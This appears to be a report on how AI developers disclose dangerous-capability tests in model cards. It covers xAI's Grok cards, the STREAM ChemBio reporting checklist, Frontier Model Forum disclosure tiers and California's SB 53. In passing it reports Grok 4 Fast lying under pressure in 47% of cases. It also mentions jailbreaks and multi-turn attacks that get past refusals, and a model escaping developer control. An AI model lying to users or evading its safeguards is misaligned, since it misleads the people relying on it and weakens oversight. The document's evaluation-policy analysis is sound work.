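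xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August and gave outsiders good reason to have wanted it sooner. xAI wrote that the model's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines" and called them its area of highest concern. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%, against 22.1% for human experts. The comparison may flatter the model, because xAI used only the text questions, while Anthropic had applied the same expert average to questions with images. xAI still judged the overall risk to be low, given the model's refusals and its filters for biological and chemical weapons.

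The delay also meant that xAI reported results for the versions "now available" in August, with safety instructions in the system prompt, the hidden text that guides a model in every conversation. The company had already changed its prompts after the launch because Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. People who used the model in July may therefore have had fewer safeguards than the card described. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the risk policy xAI published at about the same time did very little to reduce risk.

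### Whether a preview or a weaker model needs a card

The lawmakers' definition of deployment is better than Google's "experimental" label because it depends on who can use the model. Google's argument would make sense for a model that only a few trusted testers could use, since such a model may change every week and soon make a card outdated. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to everyone, and PauseAI describes the April preview as essentially the same model. Even the May update changed little in cybersecurity, the area Google watched most closely. On the main cybersecurity test, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, and the May version solved 5, 13 and 4. A card from March would still have been a fair guide in May.

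OpenAI's argument is stronger. The comparison table in Google's card confirms OpenAI's factual claim. GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 83.3% for o3, and 54.6% on repairing real software, compared with 69.1%. If a stronger model is below a capability threshold, a weaker one from the same company very probably is too, and repeating every expensive test would add little.

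This reasoning covers what a model can do, but not how well it resists misuse. GPT-4.1, for example, scored poorly on StrongReject, and a less capable model with weaker refusals could help an attacker more than a more capable model that reliably refuses. Bankston raised a related worry about Google's plan to publish one full report per model family, since versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original.

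A short card could deal with both problems. Google's May update is a reasonable example. For severe risks, the company relied on the March results wherever the earlier version had stayed below the alert threshold, said so, and repeated only some of its cybersecurity tests. It also ran its cheaper automated safety tests on the new version and checked it for child safety. OpenAI could have done the same for GPT-4.1 in a few pages by citing the o3 results and adding new tests of refusals and jailbreaks.

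### How disclosure varied in 2025

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what seven developers had published about dangerous capabilities. The table gives its findings for five of them. The xAI entry is for Grok 3, the model before Grok 4.

| Developer and model | Length of card in pages | Pages on severe risks | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 122 | 36 | High detail, at least ten tests | High detail |
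| OpenAI, o3 | 31.5 | 16 | Moderate detail | Moderate detail |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | Moderate detail | High detail |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | Minimal detail, no figures | Minimal detail, no figures |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No card | None | None | None |

The largest difference is that the first three companies gave scores that a reader could compare with those of people or other models, and the last two did not. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests but described neither the tests nor the results. This omission matters more than it would for a closed model, because anyone can download Llama 4 and Meta cannot add protections to copies people already have.

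Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, looked beyond the largest companies and graded 100 model cards from Hugging Face on eleven topics, marking each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing needs. About 65% had something on safety evaluation and about 60% on out-of-scope uses, often only in general terms. They also found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, which makes the cards hard to compare.

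Hugging Face hosts many small models with narrow purposes, so these figures don't show that a third of the developers were careless. A tool that sorts photographs of birds, for example, has little need for a section on weapons. The paper exaggerates slightly when it describes safety topics as often falling below 50%. Of the percentages it gives for such topics, only the one for interpretability, about 20%, is below 50%.

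In a separate exercise, the team had language models score the public documentation of 50 AI models. An automated search gathered the evidence for each topic, and three language models judged by majority vote how complete it was. The exercise cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The team used Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index as a reference. For the index's May 2024 edition, developers supplied the information themselves, so it could include facts that outsiders would not find, but it depended on the companies' cooperation.

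xAI's high score is hard to square with the Future of Life Institute's findings until one looks at the dates and methods. The institute examined xAI before it had published any card, and the December study rewards a company for covering a topic in detail, whether or not the results justify its conclusions. Only 5% of the total score depends on CBRN risks, the same weight as cyber risk.

Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the newest documents from five large developers. By then Google had included a section on severe risks in its Gemini 3 card. OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety tests, several of them by outside organisations, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card was the most detailed about the system as a whole. xAI concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses.

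### Why length is a poor measure

Page counts are easy to compare but depend on trivial choices. Fortune described Google's first card as six pages long, although the card's page numbers run to seven. The Future of Life Institute measured the length of Meta's card by printing a web page. Anthropic's 122-page card and OpenAI's 31.5-page card each cover two models, and Google moved much of the detail on its tests for deceptive behaviour into a separate 45-page paper.

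The share of each card that covered severe risks varied just as much. It was about 30% for Anthropic, roughly half for OpenAI and Google, and 7% for Meta. OpenAI's card had five pages on outside evaluations, while Anthropic's much longer card had two.

The range of lengths has since grown. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has about 40. Most of the Grok card covers coding, office work and engineering, and 11 pages cover safety. The institute counted ten pages on safety and severe risks in Google's 17-page card, so xAI's card is more than twice as long but has only one more page on the subject. Length is a less useful check than whether a reader can find the test, the comparison group and the score that would have changed the decision.

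### The evidence for "low risk" in Grok 4 Fast

In September 2025 xAI released Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper and quicker version of Grok 4 and a typical candidate for the intermediate level. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives three main kinds of evidence for its conclusion that the model "overall presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control".

In xAI's own refusal test, Grok 4 Fast answered 0.00 of the harmful requests, and at most 0.01 when testers added jailbreaks. These proportions are rounded, so if the test had 4,000 requests, the model could have answered up to 19 and still scored 0.00. More importantly, the requests showed a clear intent to commit a crime, which a careful attacker would hide. The model did worse on AgentHarm, a test in which it can use tools to carry out malicious tasks. Its answer rate there was 8%, or 10% with its reasoning switched off.

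xAI also compared the model's knowledge with Grok 4's and found it slightly lower. But Grok 4 was already above the experts, and so was Grok 4 Fast. It scored 54.5% on the virology test and 39% on finding errors in laboratory procedures, for which the expert averages were 22.1% and 38.4%. Those averages appear only in the earlier card, so someone who read the Grok 4 Fast card alone would not know that the model had beaten the experts. xAI correctly noted that a high score shows capability and not necessarily more risk. For the same reason, a score a little below Grok 4's does not establish that the risk is low.

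Finally, the company pointed to filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons. It did not report how many of these requests the filters catch or how often attackers get past them. It wrote only that its measures could "curtail a majority of the risk", which could mean anything from just over half to nearly all of it.

The evidence on loss of control is even weaker. On a test that pressures models to lie, Grok 4 Fast was dishonest in 47% of cases, compared with 43% for Grok 4. xAI found that a few lines of instructions about honesty would cut the rate to 21%, but it did not include them in the deployed system prompt. It recommended that developers add such instructions when truthfulness was especially important.

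The results support only the narrower conclusion that Grok 4 Fast usually refuses obvious requests for criminal help and knows somewhat less than Grok 4. Calling the risk low would also require an estimate of uplift and of how far the safeguards reduce it. The card reports no uplift trial or outside testing, and xAI never defined "low". The card's conclusion rests largely on the earlier judgement about Grok 4, which had the same gap. The actual risk may well have been low, but the card does not provide enough evidence to establish that.

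### xAI's cards in 2026

xAI now promises more than it did when it launched Grok 4. It states in xAI's *Trust & Safety* that it publishes detailed cards for each frontier model. In December 2025 xAI (2025) also updated its risk policy, which it wrote to comply with SB 53.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reused the refusal test the company had built for Grok 4. Repeating a test makes models easier to compare. However, Grok 4 had already scored close to perfect on this one, so it could reveal a serious decline but hardly any improvement. The test also consisted of single requests, so it could not show what happens when someone spreads a harmful request over a long conversation.

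The Grok 4.6 card, from August, is better in this respect. xAI tested the model's safeguards against long conversations as well as single prompts, and the model gave forbidden help in 1% of the long attacks. The company also disclosed a worse result on StrongReject, where compliance with harmful requests rose to 3.9%, from 1.5% for Grok 4.5. A list of changes at the front shows which scores xAI corrected five days after the first version. Outside evaluators, whom xAI did not name, confirmed its cybersecurity findings.

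The biology section still leaves out the most important numbers, the safety thresholds in xAI's risk policy. xAI states that Grok 4.6 is below them, "indicating limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". The model scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the expert average, but the card doesn't explain why that score counts as below the thresholds or what score would exceed them.

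The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models improved, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. The index covers much more than model cards, so xAI could publish longer and more regular cards and still fall in the ranking.

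## The STREAM standard: what a card must report about chemical and biological tests

xAI's card for Grok 4.6 left out the biology score that would have worried the company. STREAM, a checklist from August 2025, targets this kind of gap. It sets out what a developer should report in a model card about tests of chemical and biological knowledge, so that an outsider can judge whether the results support the developer's conclusion.

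Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher, wrote STREAM with seven colleagues from METR, GovAI, SecureBio and Stanford University. They started from an earlier checklist by one of the group, Luca Righetti, and revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. SecureBio writes several of the tests that developers use, so it has experience of the problem and a stake in how companies describe its work.

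### What the standard covers

*STREAM (ChemBio)* assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a bad test, and a high score is not evidence that a model is safe. The standard aims to give outside experts enough detail to find the flaws themselves. Medicine has a similar checklist, CONSORT, for reports of clinical trials.

Only information in the card itself counts. A company that uses a published test must repeat the human scores from the original paper, so that readers have all the evidence in one place.

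The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can score. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimated that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The standard therefore leaves out many tests, such as the planning trial for Claude Opus 4. STREAM does offer preliminary advice on such trials, based on interviews with people who had run them. Many of them considered planning on paper a highly dubious stand-in for a real attack.

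### The six groups of criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Meeting a criterion's minimum requirement earns half a point, and meeting its fuller requirement earns a whole point. Some criteria apply only to tests graded by people, and others only to tests graded by an AI model. A test usually uses only one kind of grader, so no more than 23 criteria normally apply to it.

Three criteria connect the test to a threat. The developer names the ability it measured, the kind of attacker it considered and the route to harm. It also reports any score that would rule the ability in or out, and whether it chose that score before running the test. It includes a sample question and answer, with any dangerous details blacked out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues for describing the attacker more precisely, because readers can't properly compare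 two companies' tests if one company assumed a lone novice and the other a trained chemist.

The largest group, with nine criteria, covers the test material and the grading. The card must state how many questions there were, what form the answers took, who wrote the answer key and who applied it. The form matters because a model can sometimes pick the right answer from a list without being able to produce it unaided. If an AI model did the grading, the card must name it and say whether anyone checked its grades against those of human experts. This check matters because automated graders tend to favour models from their own family.

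The elicitation group has three criteria, which take the most work to meet. The developer must identify the exact model version it tested, list the safeguards that were active, and describe how testers tried to bring out the model's best performance. For the last criterion, the developer must at least list the methods used, such as how testers prompted the model and whether it had web search. Full marks also require details of how testers designed the prompts, the limits on computing time, and the data used in any fine-tuning.

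The developer reports an average or maximum score, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and any scores under other conditions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, the Canadian ministry that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, shows why uncertainty matters. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 is not clearly better. The STREAM team expects both the average and the maximum to be informative in most cases, since a single dangerous answer might be enough to cause harm. Anthropic preferred the average in one of its tests of Opus 4, but a card with both figures lets readers judge for themselves.

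A developer that compares its model with people should report how many people took part, what they knew, how it recruited them, and what time, tools and incentives they had. Experts who are rushed or badly paid will score poorly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer with no human scores has to explain why and offer another reference point, which can be a stronger model's score if its own model is well behind the frontier. That option suits the smaller models that now make up most of the intermediate band, but STREAM warns of a "ratcheting" effect, the same gradual drift that Anthropic called "frog-boiling".

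Five criteria cover the step from results to conclusion:

- what the developer concluded, and which tests counted most
- what results would have led to a different conclusion
- how much better prompts and tools might raise the scores over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months for an open-weight model
- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release
- whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant

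STREAM considers a card detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks on every criterion that applies. A card that doesn't explain how the company recruited its graders therefore falls short, just like a card with nothing about elicitation. This makes the list of missing items more useful than the total score.

### Three cards from spring 2025

Three of STREAM's creators soon used it to score published reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). They covered OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and the longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google published in late June. They deliberately chose companies that already disclosed a lot, so the results probably make the industry look more transparent than it is.

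For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the card separately and wrote down their reasons. Only one did the initial scoring of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They sent their findings to each company's safety team and considered any objections. They acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades.

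For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card met the minimum or better, and for eight of those, at least one earned full marks. But no single test came close to that combined record.

| Card and test | Criteria met at least in part | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| o3, laboratory procedures | 11 | 20 |
| o3, long questions on biological threats | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 | 23 |
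| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 | 19 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of SecureBio's virology test. Google reported confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two reported human scores but no confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the others. The virology comparison favored the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, readers of Google's report could not have known that the model was near expert level.

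The o3 card shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI asked the model to choose one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio's recommended version, published after the card, requires the model to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier test had probably reached its ceiling. OpenAI reported another test much better, clearly explaining that it had replaced multiple choice with written answers.

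None of the three cards met even the minimum on the remaining seven criteria. The most important omissions were sample questions, a proper account of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. For example, Anthropic's test of 33 questions on biological weapons was private, and without a sample question readers couldn't tell whether it required recalling facts or planning a project.

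The cards also did not explain how far testers had gone to improve the models' performance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both tested versions without safety training, but it found no mention of fine-tuning for particular tasks. An attacker with access to a fine-tuning service might therefore get better performance from the models than the testers did.

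Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a later card, although Reed and colleagues recommended doing so. They had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed, and other comparisons partly support this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) credits Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with describing the test set-up, the comparison scores and the cut-offs. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) examined twelve system cards for similar details, including the software used to run the model, but only for the first capability benchmark in each card, whatever its subject.

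Outside testers now publish some of what the 2025 cards lacked. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* discloses that OpenAI had switched off its biological filters and that SecureBio also tested a version without refusal training. The report compares the scores with those of PhD-level experts and gives separate results without OpenAI's coding software. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 also gives the week in which SecureBio had access.

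STREAM gives OpenAI no credit for such details unless the company repeats them in its own card. But SecureBio has a good reason to publish separately, since it wants to prevent its findings from being taken out of context. The single-document rule made sense when the card was often the only source, but it now undervalues independent reports. Counting a report that the card clearly links to would be a sensible change.

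### Rewriting a weak entry

The STREAM team singles out "above human average" as a claim that often appears without any explanation of who the humans were. Suppose a company releases an invented model called Larch with this entry in its card:

> Larch scored above the human average on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Overall, it offers little help with biological weapons.

The next table expands the entry along the lines of STREAM, using invented details. The last column, which has no counterpart in STREAM, marks the items that matter most when a developer claims that its model lacks an ability, the usual claim at the intermediate risk level.

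| Item | Rewritten entry | For ruling an ability out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The test helps show whether Larch could guide someone with a biology degree through the laboratory work behind a known biological weapon. It does not measure hands-on skill. | Useful |
| Cut-off | A score below 50% rules out expert-level troubleshooting. The developer gave this figure to a government institute before testing. | Essential |
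| Sample question | Yeast grew on a student's first plate but not on the second. The student had sterilised the metal loop in a flame and used it at once. What went wrong? (The hot loop killed the cells.) This is one of the easier questions. | Useful |
| Grading | There were 120 questions with written answers. Two microbiologists graded each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They agreed on 92% of the answers. | Useful |
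| Version | Testers used a copy of the released model without refusal training. It still refused two questions, and graders counted both as correct. | Essential |
| Elicitation | Larch had web search and up to 20 minutes per question. Testers spent 80 hours comparing six prompts and used the best. They did not fine-tune the model on biology. | Essential |
| Result | Larch averaged 39% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 48%. Its best run scored 44%. With the released safeguards on, it averaged 15%. | Essential |
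| Human comparison | Twenty biology undergraduates averaged 31%, and 12 researchers with doctorates in microbiology averaged 58%. Both groups had two days and internet access but no AI. | Useful |
| Conclusion | Larch lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 50% or more would have led to a trial with novices. The safety team had ten working days to review the results, and one of its five members thought the cut-off was too high. | Essential |
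| Forecast | Better prompts and tools will probably add three to six points within six months. The developer will test again in three. | Essential |

The original claim was true, since Larch did beat the undergraduates. But the old entry left out the more relevant fact that Larch scored 19 points below the researchers. The claim was also an odd argument for low risk, because beating the average human sounds like a reason to worry.

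Elicitation matters so much here because a low score can result from refusals, poor prompts or missing tools as well as from a lack of capability. Larch's score of 15% with safeguards on is much weaker evidence than the 39% about what someone could do after a successful jailbreak, even though it looks safer. A high score is easier to interpret because poor elicitation cannot produce it, although the model may have memorised the answers.

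For the same reason, the top of the confidence interval matters more than the average. Larch's interval ends at 48%, just below the 50% cut-off. With only 40 questions, the same average would have an interval of roughly 24% to 54%, and the developer could no longer rule out the ability. The human scores are useful mainly for judging whether the cut-off is sensible. It is below the researchers' average, which leaves some margin for error.

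The new entry also gives critics a reasonable basis for arguing that Larch is too close to the cut-off to release without stronger safeguards, which the original entry did not. If the forecast is right, Larch's average will soon be between 42% and 45%, and the top of its interval will be above 50%.

### What is too dangerous to publish

An information hazard is the risk that publishing true information helps someone cause harm. In a model card, the clearest examples are the steps of an attack and the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Developers also worry about attention hazards, in which a report alerts malicious people to a possibility they hadn't considered. According to *AI-Bio Workstream*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, publishes material on AI and biology only after careful expert review.

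In March 2025 the Forum proposed three levels of disclosure in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, drawing on discussions among its member companies. An asterisk marks information whose disclosure level may depend on the results.

| Level | Who may see it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific field; general methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of any human participants; models tested*; sample tasks*; method of analysis*; main findings*; limitations |
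| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, important suppliers | Full threat models*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation*; general description of elicitation* |
| Private | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model*; training data; private datasets |

A developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if doing so would direct attackers to a serious weakness. The developer can share information about a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

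The Frontier Model Forum also notes that some experts want more transparency at every level when a developer makes an "inability safety claim", meaning a claim that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. These experts argue that outsiders need more detail to check such a claim, and that the details are less dangerous if the model really lacks the ability. OpenAI made this kind of claim for *gpt-oss* when it reported that the default model did not reach its indicative thresholds for High capability. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general findings, such as the level of risk.

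This argument applies well to the intermediate level, where developers rely on weak results to justify lighter safeguards. It doesn't hold completely, because a model at this level can still do some of the relevant tasks. A card that listed exactly which steps of a weapons project the model got right would be hazardous even if the overall score was low. But developers can leave out that list and still publish the cut-off, the score, the number of questions and the time the testers spent.

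### Where STREAM and the Forum disagree

STREAM and the Forum disagree most sharply over elicitation. Under STREAM, a developer should publish its methods in detail and share anything too sensitive with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. The card then includes that body's statement about the missing details. The Forum would share even a general account of elicitation only within trusted networks. It acknowledges in a footnote that many experts favour publication, but its discussions didn't produce enough agreement.

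STREAM and the Forum differ most on fine-tuning. STREAM requires a description of the training data for full marks, whereas the Forum would keep the specific data used to improve a model's biology scores private even from trusted networks. The Forum's caution is easier to defend here than for other kinds of elicitation, because a dataset that reliably makes a model better at dangerous biology would be useful to an attacker with any open-weight model, including future ones.

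Most other details of elicitation carry much less risk. Knowing that testers spent 80 hours on prompts or gave the model web search would hardly help a terrorist, and the Forum accepts in a footnote that developers could publish estimates of effort and general principles of this kind. A developer could therefore come close to STREAM's minimum without publishing anything the Forum considers hazardous. All three cards from spring 2025 fell short of that minimum, so information hazards explain at most part of the shortfall. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may also see their methods as commercially valuable.

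STREAM and the Forum conflict less sharply over threat models and conclusions. STREAM requires a card to report the type of attacker, the route to harm and the weight given to each test, while the Forum keeps full threat models and detailed interpretation within trusted networks. A short description of the attacker, such as a small group with undergraduate training and about $15,000, would probably satisfy both. It is also fairly safe for developers to publish which results would have changed their minds, because a cut-off score contains no instructions.

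The Forum recommends publishing one question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed, and STREAM has nearly the same rule. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all members of the Forum, each published its 2025 card after this recommendation, but none of the cards included a sample question. Publishing a single question poses little risk to a test with dozens of others, though some developers may fear that later models will train on it.

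STREAM's use of outside statements is a good compromise, provided the statement is specific. A government institute should judge whether the elicitation was strong enough to support the claim, because merely confirming that it has received the details tells readers very little. SecureBio has a useful rule that its own reports must disclose whether any redactions materially affect the conclusions. It also doesn't allow developers to remove results because they are unfavourable. ISED recommends a similar division between the public, trusted bodies and developers, but its default is maximum transparency, whereas the Forum widens access only when it is highly confident that doing so is safe.

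### Evaluation Cards and EvalCards

Two later proposals with similar names cover AI tests in general. The more ambitious, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), presents a public database that combines existing records about models, benchmarks and test runs rather than asking developers to fill in another form. The database flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and shows who reported each score and whether different scores are comparable.

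By June 2026 the database covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. These findings are a strong argument for publishing test settings, although the database probably contains few of the private tests that companies use to assess biological weapons risks.

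*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary that developers can write quickly and non-experts can read. The summary lists the languages and types of input tested, the scores for capability and safety, any outside risk assessments, and how testers prompted the model. The paper also proposes that each developer name a team that handles challenges to its claims and publish deadlines for responding.

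The format has no place for a cut-off or a human comparison, so it could not replace STREAM for a claim about biological weapons. But it makes missing tests easy to see. Dhar and colleagues' sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, lists eleven capability benchmarks, but every field under safety evaluations and external risk assessment reads "N.A".

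## California's SB 53: a short report for all frontier developers and a longer one for the largest

STREAM is voluntary, but California made some reporting compulsory with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote that the law filled a void left by Congress.

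### What developers must publish

The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in the online archive AGORA, sets out what the report must contain.

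| Who | What the transparency report must contain |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | The developer's website; a way for people to contact it; the release date; the languages the model supports; the types of output it produces; its intended uses; any general restrictions or conditions on use |
| Large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments made under the developer's own safety framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken to follow the framework |

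A developer can put all of this in a model card or system card, so a company that already publishes a thorough card doesn't need to publish a separate document.

None of the seven items in the short report covers the model's dangers. Anthropic's 2023 policy required more than this even in the card for an ASL-2 model. A small company with a very powerful model could comply with SB 53 by publishing a page of product information. It would have to disclose any general restrictions on use, but the law doesn't require it to impose any, to look for misuse, or to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

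Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other topics, how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect unreleased model weights and manage the risks of using models internally. The law sets the topics, but each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. A company that used no outside evaluators could satisfy the law by disclosing that it used none.

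The rule on timing is stronger. A company has to publish the report before or at the same time as it deploys the model, which means making the model available to a third party for use. The only exception is access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. If this law had applied in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the compute threshold, Google would probably have owed a report on the day it opened its "experimental" model to everyone. OpenAI said it published no card for GPT-4.1 because it had better models, but that would also have been irrelevant, since only the amount of computation would have mattered.

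### Which harms count

The longer report is about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
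- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out much of what a model at the intermediate risk level might do. If a model helps a criminal gang shut down a power grid, the damage could exceed $1 billion, but the second route wouldn't cover it because the gang is directing the attack and that route requires the model to act without meaningful supervision. Help with a weapon is probably outside the definition too if the help falls short of expert level. The largest companies test for both kinds of help anyway because their own policies call for it.

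The baseline is more demanding. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes "from a source other than a foundation model". It can therefore cite a textbook or a scientific paper, but not a rival's chatbot. Anthropic chose nearly the same baseline in 2023, and both baselines keep small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed.

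### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. But it doesn't have to disclose whether its conclusions depend on the redacted material. METR negotiated the right to disclose this when it assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. California could reasonably ask developers for a similar table, since it would reveal few secrets.

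SB 53 also prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. This rule should deter lying, but it is poorly suited to preventing claims based on thin evidence. A company that calls a model low-risk after a few weak tests, as xAI did with Grok 4 Fast, may sincerely believe the claim.

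The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit might hurt a company's reputation enough to matter more than the fine.

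The penalty clause in the AGORA text covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer has a legal duty to publish the short report and to tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but faces no civil penalty under this clause for failing to do either. SB 53 leaves the developer's obligations under other laws in place, so the attorney general might still have a case under those laws.

### Compute as the dividing line

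SB 53 sorts models by computation and companies by revenue, neither of which measures what a model can do. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can usually tell before training whether a model will cross it, whereas capability is hard to predict and, as the tests of Claude Opus 4 showed, hard to measure afterwards. The revenue threshold spares young companies the cost of extensive paperwork, but a company with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could build one of the world's most capable models and have to produce only the short report.

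In December 2026 Anthropic released information showing that training computation had become a much less reliable guide to a model's capability. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was responding to OpenAI's proposal for measuring and limiting the pace of AI development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives data on how well Anthropic's models predict text before later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

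SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, so a figure for the original run alone would not show that those models fall outside the law. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on social media that Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning. The two methods of counting therefore appear to match, and most of the year's Claude models were probably not "frontier models" in California.

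Two models built from the same training run can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations on an original training run and build two products from the result. The first needs another 1 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^25, so the developer doesn't have to publish a report. The second needs 3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so the developer must publish one. A small model trained on a large model's answers might have an even lower total, because the definition doesn't mention the computation used to train the large model.

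Anthropic almost certainly remains a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough and "most" implies that some Claude models were above it. Its framework and its quarterly reports to the state on internal use would continue to cover those models. For a model below the threshold, though, the company would not have to publish a transparency report, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would not apply. The whistleblower protections cover dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, so an employee could still safely report a problem with a smaller Claude model.

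Anthropic hasn't published a list of which models are above and below the line. One commenter on backslashN's post guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it and that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. If this outsider's guess is roughly right, SB 53 exempts several successors of Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic could not rule out the ability to help people make weapons. Outsiders can't easily check, because transparency reports don't have to state how much computation was used.

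The gap has done little visible harm so far because Anthropic publishes long cards anyway. Its September card for Claude Opus 5.5 contains risk assessments under both its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote for SB 53. Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones, and says outside testing supported its findings on automated research. A card like this would serve as a transparency report whether or not the model was above the threshold. But a law is meant to bind companies that want to publish less, and the gap lets them do so legally.

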